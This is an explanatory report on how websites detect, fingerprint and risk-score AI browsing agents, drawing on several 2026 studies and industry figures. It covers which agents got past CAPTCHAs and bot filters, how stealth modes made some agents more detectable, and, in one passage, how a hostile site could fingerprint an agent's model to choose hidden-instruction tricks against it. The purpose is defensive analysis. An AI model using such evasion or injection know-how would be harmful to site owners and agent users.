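# Judging AI agents by intent and outcome rather than by being automated

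## Why websites are moving from blocking bots to judging what visitors do

A bot is software that visits a website without a person operating it step by step, such as a crawler that reads pages for a search engine or a script that tries stolen passwords on a bank's login page. For most of the web's history, the people who run websites treated automation as a sign of abuse and made exceptions for a few bots they knew by name. AI agents have made this approach harder to justify, because blocking one can turn away a customer. An AI agent is a bot that uses a language model to pursue a goal set by a person or company, such as finding a cheaper flight or filling in an insurance form. Its operator is the company or person that runs it and answers for its traffic, and its user is the person on whose behalf it acts. When Muse, Meta's personal agent, fills a shopping basket, Meta is the operator and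 the shopper is the user. The shop's website is the site, which receives the agent's requests, and the people who run it decide how to treat them.

### What a site can tell about a visitor

A visit reaches a site as a series of requests, each asking a server for a page, a picture or some data. Every request carries an IP address, the network address to which the server must reply, and most travel over an encrypted connection whose technical details vary from program to program. The visiting software also supplies its own name in a line of text called the User-Agent header. The server can add its own observations, such as the time of day. Until the visitor logs in, that is roughly all the information a site has, according to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). Cloudflare filters traffic for websites, and *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear,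 reports that more than a fifth of the web is behind its network.

Websites get only weak clues about who or what is visiting. An IP address may belong to a single household or to a VPN, which routes many people's traffic through shared addresses. The User-Agent header contains whatever the software's author put there, and Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) found that 41% of bot attacks posed as the Chrome browser. After the server sends its response, the site cannot know whether a person reads it or a program stores it in a database.

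### Why automation could stand in for abuse

Sites knew so little about their visitors that they treated automation as a sign of abuse. This was a good shortcut because the most common abuses are worthwhile only at scale. The clearest case is credential stuffing, in which an attacker takes names and passwords leaked from one site and tries them on others, hoping people have reused them. If one pair in a thousand still works, someone typing by hand might work all day to get into a single account, while a script that tries a hundred pairs a second gets into a new one every ten seconds. Scrapers, who copy a site's content in bulk, need thousands of pages for the copy to be useful. Ticket scalpers have to buy faster than fans do, and a seller of fake reviews needs hundreds of fake accounts. Cloudflare's *Glossary* still defines a bot as software that can be used for good, as search crawlers are,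 or "for evil", and lists credential stuffing and hoarding stock as examples of evil uses.

Abuse at scale needs automation, because most of it would be unprofitable without the software, but a visitor can be automated without being abusive. Websites could safely assume that bots were abusive only while harmless bots were few, or familiar enough to list.

The older defences depend on that condition. The mildest is robots.txt, a text file listing the pages that crawlers are asked to leave alone. Cloudflare (2025) likens it to a "keep out" sign, since the file can't stop a crawler whose operator ignores it. Address blocking is stronger. If one IP address sends ten times as many requests as the others, the server stops answering it. A careful site allows for VPNs by raising the limit on shared addresses, from 10 requests a second to 100 in Cloudflare's example. CAPTCHAs set a puzzle that people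 were supposed to solve more easily than software. Allowlists exempt known crawlers, such as Google's, once the site or its security company has checked that the requests come from the operator they name.

Many sites never had even this much protection. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) found a bot-defence product on about 19% of 29.9 million live business domains. The product was usually Google's reCAPTCHA, which often seems to guard only a contact form. Rijo (2026) reported in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that when the security company DataDome sent ten test bots to each of 21,491 sites, 65.3% of the sites let all ten through.

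None of these tools works well on agents. TechSpot (2026) observes that engineers designed them for search crawlers, spam networks and credential stuffing, whereas an agent compares products and fills in forms much as its user would. The large AI companies give each of their crawlers a distinct name, so a site can refuse one and admit another, but an agent that drives an ordinary browser uses none of those names. Rules that block data-centre addresses also turn away shoppers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, describes a sample of Muse's traffic in which 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks, because each user's agent works in a browser on a rented machine. A CAPTCHA tests a visitor only once, but Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report from Cloudflare's own measurements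 that sessions often pass from a person to an agent and back. A puzzle that a person solved on arrival therefore doesn't show whether a person or an agent later places the order.

### Where the shortcut breaks

The accuracy of a ban on bots changes with the mix of traffic. A hypothetical shop's website receives 1,000 visits in an hour. Software makes 200 of them, of which 180 are abusive and 20 come from agents doing tasks for their users. If the shop recognises and blocks every automated visit, it stops the 180 abusive ones but also wrongly blocks the 20 made for users, so 90% of its blocks are correct.

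Later, agents become popular. The shop still receives 1,000 visits an hour, but software now makes 600 of them, of which 180 are abusive, as before. The ban still stops those 180 visits, but it also blocks 420 legitimate ones. Seven in ten blocks are now false positives (legitimate visits treated as abusive), even though the detector is no worse than it was.

Whether the ban is still worthwhile depends on how much damage each kind of error does. In the first hour, the ban makes sense as long as an abusive visit does the shop more than one ninth as much damage as losing a user. In the later hour, an abusive visit has to do more than two and a third times as much damage as losing a user. A bank might well keep the ban under those conditions, though a shop that sells socks probably would not.

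It is hard to say how far real traffic has moved in this direction, and the most familiar figures come from companies that sell bot defences. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. Thales (2024), the group that owns Imperva, gave 49.6% for 2023. In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken humans. *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (Thubron, 2026) gave the share as about 56%, with a peak of 62% that week.

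Cloudflare's figure covers only requests for web pages. TechnologyChecker used the same Cloudflare database to look at requests of every kind, including those for the pictures and data that pages load. It found that bots made 35.5% of these requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, so people still made almost two-thirds. Bots had also made most page requests before June. Cloudflare's own review of 2025 found that humans made only about 43% of them in January of that year and 47% in early December. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* correctly objects that Prince presented the page-only number as a fact about the whole internet, and accuses him of doing so to promote a service that charges crawlers.

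The companies also count different things. Cloudflare counts a request as a bot if its software scores it from 1 to 29 on a scale that ends at 99, according to its *Bot classes*. A change in scoring can therefore look like a change in traffic. On 24 September 2026 the worldwide bot share jumped by about two percentage points, with rises on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and TechnologyChecker suspects a reclassification. Imperva measures traffic to the applications it defends, where attackers are concentrated. Fastly, another network company, counted 29% of traffic as bots in the third quarter of 2025, according to Newswav's *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says*. In *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says that no standard measure exists because no provider can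 observe the whole web. Request counts are also a poor guide to the number of people behind the requests. In Prince's example, a person shopping for a camera visits five websites, while an agent doing the same task might visit 5,000.

Automated traffic is growing, but the published counts do not show the pattern that caused the invented shop's trouble, in which harmless automation grew while abuse stayed level. Thales reports that bad bots made up 32% of all traffic in 2023. ITPro's *AI is helping bad bots take over the internet* gives 37% for 2024, and Thales reports 40% for 2025. By subtraction from the totals, the remaining bots fell from about 18% of traffic to 13%. Of Fastly's 29%, 25 points were unwanted bots and fewer than four were wanted ones, a mix close to that of the shop's first hour. Companies that sell bot defences have some reason to call bots bad, but these figures give no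 evidence that automation had become a useless warning sign by the end of 2025.

AI agents that act for a person are still rare. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) classed 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors as such agents and 44% as other bots, over 30 days ending in late November 2026. The sample comes from a few dozen customers of a new detection service, so the exact share is unreliable, but it is probably small.

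Sites already have reason to care about agents because of how fast agent traffic is growing and which pages it reaches. Pogorelec reports that DataDome counted 12.5 million requests from agents that drive a browser in August 2026 and 58.2 million in September, partly because Muse became fully available that month. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* that 85% of agent requests in another company's October data went to product and search pages. Packer cites a Microsoft study which found that a quarter of agent sessions reached a checkout. Few random visitors get that far, so a shop that bans agents may lose many more orders than the traffic statistics suggest.

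### Wanted bots and unwanted humans

In April 2026, Cloudflare also argued against judging visitors by whether they are automated, on grounds that do not depend on traffic counts. It wrote, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." The company argues that what engineers call human detection has only ever detected the habits of people using a keyboard, a screen and a browser, and that those habits are changing. A chief executive has the browser summarise the news, a fan automates the booking of concert tickets that go on sale at night, someone with poor sight uses a screen reader, and an employer sends all its staff's traffic through one proxy. A site would normally welcome all these people, but any of them may fail a test for typical human behaviour.

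A site's owner needs to know whether a request is part of an attack, whether a crawler sends back enough readers to justify the load it causes, whether a customer would normally log in from a given country, and whether somebody is faking ad views. Knowing that a visitor is human answers none of these questions. Cloudflare also gives the example of a service that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 200. It has to drop half, and it can drop them at random, which is crude but works. To do better, it needs some idea of which requests bring value and which only add load, and both people and software send requests of each kind.

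Cloudflare then overstates its case by claiming that there is "no meaningful difference" between an AI assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand. As Cloudflare explains in the same article, a person's browser displays the page, including its advertisements, but an agent may fetch the raw data and display nothing. The publisher cannot tell whether the copy serves one reader or helps to train a model for a million. Automation therefore matters in itself to a site that depends on advertising, and this is one of several reasons to refuse agents that have no harmful purpose. Cloudflare concedes that the ability to detect automation "remains critical". It also has a commercial interest, since it sells bot defences and is helping to develop anonymous tokens that would serve as evidence of a visitor's good conduct.

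Cloudflare's warning is still worth taking seriously. If sites can no longer tell different kinds of visitors apart, it expects many of them to require an account before showing any content. That would hurt casual readers who want to read one article without logging in, as well as scrapers.

The research firm Forrester has come to a similar view. Its *Bot Management Graduates* says that in 2019 companies bought software to tell whether a visitor was a bot. Later they wanted to tell good bots from bad ones and both from people. Forrester argues that they now need to decide how far to trust a visitor and to know whether an agent acts for a particular customer, and it has renamed the product category "bot and agent trust management".

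Websites seem to be blocking more crawlers than before. In the third quarter of 2026, 37.3% of crawler requests ended in a 4xx error code, up from 14.4% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's analysis of Cloudflare's data. Those codes cover missing pages as well as refusals, but missing pages probably don't explain so steep a rise. Some of the new blocking is already based on a crawler's purpose rather than on its being automated. Weiss and colleagues write that since 2025 Cloudflare has, by default on all new domains, blocked crawlers that collect AI training data, though owners can allow them.

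### Four questions in place of one

Sorting visitors into humans and bots treats four questions as one: whether the visitor is automated, who runs it, whom it serves, and what its aims and effects are.

Knowing that a visitor is automated, or who runs it, reveals little about what it is there to do, as Meta's traffic illustrates. According to Pogorelec, two Meta crawlers sent 12.4 billion requests across DataDome's network in the third quarter of 2026, and Muse sent 29.1 million in its first 12 days of full availability. Meta runs all of this automated traffic, but the crawlers collect pages that no particular person is waiting for, whereas a Muse request usually means that someone wants a form filled in or a price checked. Even then, the site does not know what that person intends, because a thief with a stolen card can use the same agent as an honest shopper. The shop also loses the money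 if the thief types in the card number by hand, with no automation involved.

Intent is the goal behind a visit or an action. Servers don't receive it with the request, so an observer has to infer it from the visitor's behavior, the context or what the visitor declares. Outcome is what the visit causes, such as a paid order, a stolen account or a server too overloaded to respond. Security companies often use "intent" in another sense. When Imperva asks whether traffic "aligns with business intent", it means the site's intent, and an agent that compares prices might fail that test without meaning any harm.

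Agents with harmless aims can still cause harm. If forty agents each request five pages a second from the same small shop, looking for the best price for their own users, the shop's server receives 200 requests a second. It can answer only 100, so it drops half of them, including some from people trying to pay. The shop will find no malice in its logs, and the sensible response is a rate limit or a queue.

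A failed theft shows the opposite mismatch, with harmful intent but no harmful outcome. A script tries 10,000 leaked passwords on the shop's login page overnight, slowly enough not to strain the site, and none of them works. The shop loses no accounts or money. But the person behind the script may well return with a new list, and a site that acts only after a loss would ignore the warning.

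## How websites detect AI agents, and what detection cannot tell them

Some AI agents identify themselves to websites. To find the others, sites use fingerprinting, which means recognising software by technical traits of its connection, browser or behaviour. Fingerprinting works because every development team chooses its own libraries and settings, and those choices show in the traffic even when a program identifies itself falsely.

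Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tried the method on agents across several layers of the connection at once. They built ten copies of a small website, left one open and defended the other nine in different ways. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, they sent 12 automated tools to these sites and visited by hand, which gave 1,383 usable visits. Three of the tools, including cURL, only download pages. Another three, including Playwright, let a programmer's script drive a real browser. The other six were AI agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern.

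Where an agent runs affects how much it reveals to websites. In this test, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern ran in a browser on their operators' cloud machines. OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and Crawl4AI ran on the user's computer, and Browser Use ran in both places.

### What each layer reveals

A website receives a visitor's network address before anything else. Commercial databases record which addresses belong to data centres and which to home internet providers. ChatGPT Agent always came from a single network, and the database the researchers used listed 88% of its addresses as data-centre ones. Visits from the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern came from about 35 networks each, and the database listed only 1–2% of their addresses as data-centre ones, because both companies route traffic through home connections in the United States. An agent running on the user's own computer has the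 user's own address, so the address can't be used to tell the two apart.

The next step is the TLS handshake, which sets up an encrypted connection. The visiting program opens it with an unencrypted message that lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Different programs send different lists, and a method called JA4 condenses each list into a short code. Fayolle and colleagues found 21 codes in their traffic. ChatGPT Agent had a code that no other tool shared. Its list of encryption methods was unusually long, perhaps so that it can connect to old websites. Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw mostly had the same codes as a person using Chrome, because Chrome itself sends the message.

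Differences between handshakes sometimes come from the computer rather than the agent. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran six agents 30 times each and found that the order of the encryption methods in the handshake split them into two groups. Chrome changes this order depending on whether the processor has built-in circuits for AES, a common encryption method, so the two groups probably reflect the machines the agents ran on.

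Once the connection is open, every request carries HTTP headers, lines of text about the browser and the data it is requesting. A false name in the User-Agent header is convincing only if the other headers match it. In 93% of requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, two headers named different browsers. In 89% of cases, Browser Use sent requests that no normal browser would make. An example would be a request for a picture embedded in a page, with a label indicating that the request didn't come from a page. Skyvern's headers were closest to those of an ordinary browser. An agent that works inside the user's Chrome sends Chrome's own headers, so a site has less evidence of automation. ChatGPT Agent identifies itself with a cryptographic signature.

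The site can learn more by running a script in the visitor's browser to read the screen size, the installed fonts, the number of processor cores and whether the browser allows notifications. Cloud agents stand out because their operators run them on standard machines. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, and Skyvern always reported 32 cores. When an agent runs on a user's own computer, the script mostly describes that computer. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome on one Mac and got the same browser fingerprint from all three.

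Behaviour takes the longest to collect, since the script has to wait for the visitor to move the mouse, scroll or type. A local agent also looks least like its user in this layer. Wang and colleagues compared seven agents with 56 students as they booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. The students' mouse pointers moved across the page in continuous paths, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to what they were about to click. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Perplexity's Comet pasted whole phrases into text boxes, and Claude for Chrome normally changed the contents of a box without pressing any keys. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus did type, but the gaps between their keystrokes averaged less than 10 milliseconds, and were far shorter and much more regular than the students'.

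Some differences one might expect did not appear. Skyvern and Manus pressed the delete key about as often as the students, though probably for other reasons. Skyvern often typed an answer, deleted it and typed a variant, while Manus pressed delete before it started to fill in a box. A rule that treated corrections as a sign of a human would therefore have failed. ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer than the students.

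### Passing a defence and escaping notice

Fayolle and colleagues also measured whether common defences stop agents. Most of the AI agents had to open the page, fill in a three-field form and submit it with a code that changed on every visit. Crawl4AI, which is designed mainly for crawling, only had to fetch the code. The table shows how many tools passed each defence with optional stealth modes switched off. An agent counts as passing if it got through with at least one of the language models tested.

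| Defence | Scripted tools let through (of 6) | AI agents let through (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 5 | 6 |
| Blocking by User-Agent name | 5 | 6 |
| Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without a puzzle | 3 | 5 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA | 0 | 3 |
| Anubis, which makes the browser solve a calculation | 3 | 6 |
| Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHAs | 0 | 5 |
| Cloudflare's free bot-blocking tools | 6 | 5 |
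| robots.txt, name blocking, Prosopo and Anubis together | 0 | 3 |
| robots.txt, name blocking, Turnstile and Cloudflare's free tools together | 0 | 4 |

OpenClaw passed every defence with both models it used, and Claude for Chrome passed them all with one of its two models. With the other, it found the right place on the Prosopo puzzle but failed to click it. ChatGPT Agent solved Prosopo but then got stuck at Turnstile, whose check never finished. These agents ran on models released in 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models would probably do better on the puzzles.

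Among the older defences, robots.txt stopped only one scripted tool, scrapy, which follows the file by default. Anubis stopped only the three tools that cannot run a page's scripts. Cloudflare's free defences let cURL through even when it used its own name. The researchers traced this to their university's network addresses, because the bot-fighting feature acts only on traffic from known data centres. The tools they tested might have been blocked more often if run from a rented server.

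The agents' stealth modes, meant to hide automation, often backfired. Crawl4AI and Browser Use both passed reCAPTCHA normally but failed it in stealth mode. Crawl4AI's stealth mode also failed Turnstile, which the normal version had passed, but it got past the Cloudflare tools that had stopped the normal version. A stealth mode changes some of the browser's traits but not others, so the traits begin to contradict each other. Crawl4AI's stealth mode, for example, reported a non-standard notification setting. The problem with Browser Use's stealth mode was that its traffic came from data-centre addresses with a poor reputation.

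A site operator who detects a disguised agent learns little about its purpose. Companies advertise stealth modes in ordinary products, and someone who only wants to compare prices may turn one on because so many sites block agents.

Although several agents passed most or all of the defences, Fayolle and colleagues could recognise all of them afterwards. They trained a classifier on 80% of the visits to identify the tool or human behind each one, then tested it on the rest. It was right 59.6% of the time using only network addresses and 45.4% using only the TLS handshake. Its accuracy was 80.6% with those two layers combined, 93.1% with browser traits alone, and 99.3% with all the layers. The defences let agents through partly because each one uses only some of this information.

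The 99.3% figure is from a narrow test in which all the human visits came from the researchers themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux computers. The local agents ran on those same computers, so the classifier must have found real differences between agent and person there. But the test doesn't show how it would classify a visit from a stranger's phone or a ten-year-old Windows laptop. Even a small error rate matters on a live site. If one visit in 500 comes from an agent, as in Packer's sample, and about half of all visits come from people, a detector that mistakes one person in 200 for an agent will flag more people than agents.

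### Detectors that had never seen an agent

Most commercial detectors were trained on two kinds of visitor, people and conventional bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how such detectors classify AI agents. They trained four kinds of machine-learning model to separate people from bots by their mouse, click, scroll and typing patterns, then tested each model on 1,025 sessions in which Claude carried out web tasks, such as filling in forms, logging in and reading Wikipedia.

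A simple neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. A more elaborate one, SAINT, classified 34.5% as human, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified 30.0% as human. The fourth model, XGBoost, also uses decision trees and classified every agent session as a bot. The researchers then added "agent" as a third category and trained new detectors with examples of all three. These detectors were three kinds of model, each trained ten times on different samples. They identified every agent session and never classified a human or bot session as an agent.

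Choudhary and colleagues conclude that two categories cannot represent three kinds of visitor. That is true if a site wants to handle agents separately, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the 39.1%, because XGBoost used the same two categories and missed nothing. The researchers call its success coincidental because it relied on the absence of scroll and mouse events, but their three-category detectors rely on absent events too. They also accept that a two-category detector would catch agents if its training data included agents labelled as bots. The improvement probably comes more from adding examples of agents to the training data than from giving them their own category.

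The missing events are a trace of the automation software. When a person moves a mouse to a button and clicks it, the browser reports many small movements before the click. The person then holds the button down for a varying time, perhaps a tenth of a second. Claude controlled its browser through Playwright. The language model chose which button to press, and Playwright told the browser to click it. The browser then reported a click with little or no movement before it and a hold of less than two thousandths of a second. The agent had no mouse wheel, so its scrolling produced no wheel signal.

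The researchers had also expected the model's reasoning to show up in an agent's timing, as a pause followed by a burst of actions, so they designed four measurements to capture that rhythm. But a detector using only two other measurements, the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in click length, still found every agent. It also found all 524 sessions in which the agent's pointer followed paths recorded from real people, because a human path doesn't change how Playwright delivers a click.

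An ordinary script that used Playwright in the same way would therefore leave much the same trace, even with no language model involved. An agent that controls the computer another way might leave no such trace, but the study didn't test one.

The study has three other limits:

- The bots were synthetic. The researchers generated 5,000 bot sessions from statistical descriptions of how bots behave. They argue that the 39.1% doesn't depend on this, because the people and the agents were real. But the detectors learned from the synthetic bots where to draw the line between bot and human, so other bots would probably have given another figure.
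- There was only one agent, Claude driven through Playwright. The researchers expect similar tools to leave similar traces but did not check.
- The people were solving CAPTCHAs, a task that needs a lot of mouse movement and no typing or scrolling. The researchers removed every measurement connected with typing and scrolling, and the detectors still found all the agents. They could not remove the difference in mouse use. Someone who reads a long article or fills in a form with the Tab key also produces few mouse events, and the data contain nobody like that.

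### Telling one agent from another

A site may want to know which agent is visiting, for instance to admit one company's product and refuse another's. Wang and colleagues tested whether this was possible by running each of their seven agents 1,000 times and training a classifier to name the agent or recognise a student. They scored the classifier by F1, which falls when it misses cases or raises false alarms and reaches 1 when it does neither. It scored 0.82 using only browser traits, because some agents shared a fingerprint. It scored 0.999 using only behaviour, and 1 using both.

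Those scores come from tasks the classifier was trained on. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. An agent that fills in a long form produces different events from one that browses a shop, and the classifier had partly learned the task. Adding browser traits brought all three scores back above 0.93. Scores for the combination improved little after the first minute of a visit.

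Wang and colleagues then put Cloudflare's free bot controls on their site. Six of the seven agents completed all their tasks, and only Manus was unable to finish. Manus is on Cloudflare's public list of verified bots, so it was probably blocked because it had identified itself. The study did not include Cloudflare's paid products.

Kang and colleagues identified visitors with 100% accuracy in a test with six agents, 30 people and a seven-page website designed to bring out differences between them. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer moved over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. When the researchers compared layers of data, behaviour identified the visitor in every case, the timing of requests in 85.7%, HTTP headers in 82.0% and the TLS handshake in 76.7%. For a site that needs to decide early, the combined layers scored an F1 of just over 0.6 after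 three requests.

Some of this success may come from how the test was set up. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had them use a laptop the researchers owned, so a classifier could recognise "human" connections partly by recognising that machine. When the researchers removed the traits most likely to identify a machine, the score for recognising people by the TLS handshake fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Four of the agents also skipped the last page in every run, which may have made them easier to detect because the list of pages visited was one of the behavioural measurements.

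The network traces of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were almost the same, and the classifier never identified Gemini correctly from the handshake alone or the headers alone. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three may share infrastructure. It seems more likely that all three may have been using the same browser, since developers who use such models through a programming interface usually supply the browser themselves.

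Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, asked whether a site can also tell which language model is making an agent's decisions. They connected 14 models to the same browser-control software and gave each one the same 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. A script on the page recorded every click, scroll and key press, and a classifier used these records to identify the model. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the classifier recognised ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite with an F1 of 0.96. Its weakest result was 0.45, for a small GLM model on a shopping task. The classifier needed a fairly long visit, as its average F1 was 0.27 after ten events and 0.72 after a hundred.

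The main clue was timing, such as how long a model waited before it acted and how much the wait varied. Choudhary and colleagues found that the rhythm of thinking added nothing, but their detectors only had to separate agents from people, which they could do from the automation software alone. When every agent uses the same software, the models' own habits are the main remaining difference.

Those habits are hard to recognise when the driving program changes. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one driving program and tested it on another, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Training it on both brought its score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier was also poor at detecting models missing from its training data, and new models appear every few weeks.

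A website that can recognise which model an agent uses creates a risk for the agent's user. Some models are vulnerable to particular tricks, such as instructions hidden in a page, and a hostile site can choose a trick that works on the visiting model. It could also serve that model confusing pages that waste computing time the user pays for, while an inspector using a different model sees nothing wrong.

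### Testing for a language model

Some services want to admit AI agents but keep out simple scripts that pretend to be agents. For these services, *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a kind of reverse CAPTCHA that a language model can pass easily and a simple script cannot. The server fills a template with invented facts to produce a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, then asks a question about it. In one example, the visitor has to say which of two cell receptors had the higher value in a laboratory test, with the relevant numbers scattered among many irrelevant ones. Because the server chose the facts, it can check the answer in a fraction of a millisecond.

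Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. Two simple text-processing scripts scored 21% and 4%. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens (words or parts of words) per question and typically took between one and six seconds to answer. The method depends on keeping the templates secret, so a determined attacker who collected enough questions could probably write a better script.

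Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without giving visitors a test. They recorded 720 visits to a copy of an online shop. Twelve people made 72 of the visits, bots made 432 and agents made 216. Four classifiers used browser traits and behaviour to label the visits. On a shopping task that was not in their training data, they were right 95.8% of the time on average. They recognised all 24 human visits in the test data, and every mistake confused a bot with an agent. Bots and agents that used the same tools had identical TLS and header fingerprints, as expected if those layers describe the tools.

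Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that a language model took part. Xu and Li point out that an attacker can use a model to pass, just as criminals have long paid people to solve CAPTCHAs. Unless the site repeats the test, the attacker can also use a model to pass once and a simple script for the rest.

### The same fingerprint on two errands

With these methods, a site can detect that a visitor is automated, often identify the product, and sometimes identify the language model it uses. None of the studies tried to distinguish honest uses of an agent from dishonest ones, and the layers they measured give little reason to think this would work.

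Suppose a woman asks Claude for Chrome to buy her brother a teapot, and a thief asks the same agent to buy a teapot with a stolen card, to see whether the card still works. Both agents run on home computers with ordinary home IP addresses. Chrome sends the same handshake and headers for each, and the page's script detects a normal laptop both times. Both agents jump to the search box, fill in the delivery form without pressing a key and click "Pay". Even a detector that recognises Claude for Chrome perfectly will therefore give the shop the same result for both purchases.

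If the thief tries twelve cards in ten minutes, the shop can notice the run of declined payments, which is the kind of behavior risk scores use. It would be just as suspicious from a person, so the agent's fingerprint adds nothing to that evidence. But if the first card works, the shop has a paid order for a teapot and may not learn of the theft until the card's owner complains.

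## Scoring a visitor's behaviour and inferring what it intends

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a request or session is to be harmful, based on evidence about the visitor's behaviour, such as a run of declined payments.

### How a risk score is built

Stripe, which processes card payments for other businesses, scores every payment for fraud risk, as Manapat explained in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk from around 2018. Its engineers took past payments and recorded thousands of signals about each, such as whether the card came from the same country as the IP address and how often banks had declined the card in the past day. They also recorded whether the cardholder later disputed the payment as fraud. From these examples, a machine-learning model learned which combinations of signals tend to come before a dispute. The model scores each new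 payment, and the business decides how to use the score. In Manapat's example, the business blocks every payment that scores above 50.

Scores for website visits are calculated in much the same way, from signals such as the pages requested, the number of failed logins and the visitor's fingerprint. The scales differ between companies, and Stripe's score rises with risk while Google's reCAPTCHA score falls. Google Cloud's *Annotate assessments* shows a sample result in which a visitor scores 0.1 and the only reason listed is "AUTOMATION". A site that buys a risk score may therefore get little more than a judgement of whether the visitor is a bot.

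Most of the evidence about intent comes from the session, the whole series of requests from one visitor, because single requests look alike. A customer who has forgotten a password and an attacker making a fortieth guess under a fortieth username both produce a failed login. Only the attacker's 39 earlier attempts make the fortieth suspicious. Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, contrasts two visits by an AI agent. In one, the agent searches for a product, adds it to the basket, logs in and pays. In the other, it logs in under several accounts during a sale and tries to buy many products, probably for a scalper, though any single step could have come from the first visit.

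Even a session can be too small a unit to score. If the attacker sends each guess from a different home IP address, the site records forty sessions with one failure each. To detect the attack, it has to count failures across all its visitors or group them under an identity that lasts longer than a session. The second option may be easier for payments made by agents. Srivastava and Paul (2026) found in *Agentic Commerce Bench* that only 0.47% of the live payments they studied carried a session identifier, while all carried an agent identifier.

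### An example with odds

The arithmetic behind a score is easiest to follow with odds, the ratio of abusive visits to legitimate ones. Suppose 2% of visits to a shop's login page are abusive, so the odds of abuse are 1 to 49. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more common it is in abusive visits than in legitimate ones. If automation is twice as common in abusive visits, learning that a visitor is automated doubles the odds to 2 to 49.

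The visitor then tries forty account names in a minute. If this is fifty times as common in abusive visits as in legitimate ones, the odds of abuse rise to 100 to 49. If the visitor instead logs in correctly at the first attempt, which is a fifth as common in abusive visits as in legitimate ones, the odds fall to 0.4 to 49.

| What the shop knows | Odds of abuse | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|
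| Nothing yet | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| The visitor is automated | 2 to 49 | about 4% |
| It is automated and tries forty names in a minute | 100 to 49 | about 67% |
| It is automated and logs in correctly at once | 0.4 to 49 | under 1% |

With these invented figures, an agent that logs in correctly is less suspicious than a visitor about whom the shop knows nothing.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that one signal doesn't make the other more likely, either among abusive visits or among legitimate ones. The signals in the example aren't independent, because nobody can type forty account names in a minute by hand. Every visitor who tries that many is automated, so the shop may have counted the automation twice. If the factor of 50 came from comparing all visits, the correct odds are 50 to 49, or about 51%. The answer of 67% is right only if the shop calculated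 the factor from automated visits alone. Models that learn from combinations of signals can avoid much of this double counting, which is one reason companies train a model instead of multiplying factors from a list.

### When to block

The shop still has to decide how high a probability justifies a block. Let p be the probability that a visit is abusive, L the loss from serving an abusive visitor and V the value lost by refusing a good one. Serving the visitor costs pL on average, and refusing costs (1 − p)V. Blocking is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)V, which rearranges to:

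p > V / (V + L)

At the checkout, the shop might lose $5 of profit by refusing a good customer and $95 by accepting a fraudulent order. The threshold is 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%. On a page of product reviews, serving a scraper might cost the shop about as much as losing a reader, so V roughly equals L and the threshold is about 50%. A single threshold for the whole site would either let too much fraud through the checkout or turn away too many readers.

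An automated visitor with no other evidence against it has about a 4% chance of being abusive, which is below both thresholds, but only narrowly at the checkout. If 3% of visits were abusive instead of 2%, automation alone would raise that probability to 5.8%. The shop would then save money by refusing every agent that had nothing in its favour, even though about 94% of them were harmless.

Most sites can also challenge a visitor, for instance by sending a code to the customer's phone. Suppose a challenge costs the shop $1 for each good visitor, because some give up, and stops 80% of abusive visitors. With the checkout figures above, its average cost is (1 − p) × 1 for the good visitors plus p × 0.2 × 95 for the abusive ones who get through. Challenging is cheaper than serving the visitor unchallenged when p is above 1.3%, and cheaper than blocking when p is below about 17%. The shop should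 therefore challenge the automated visitor at 4% but not the one that has logged in correctly.

The case for a challenge weakens as abusive visitors learn to pass it. If it stops only 20% of them, either serving or blocking is at least as good, whatever the probability that the visitor is abusive. Most of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested passed reCAPTCHA and Turnstile, so such challenges may stop few people who use agents for abuse.

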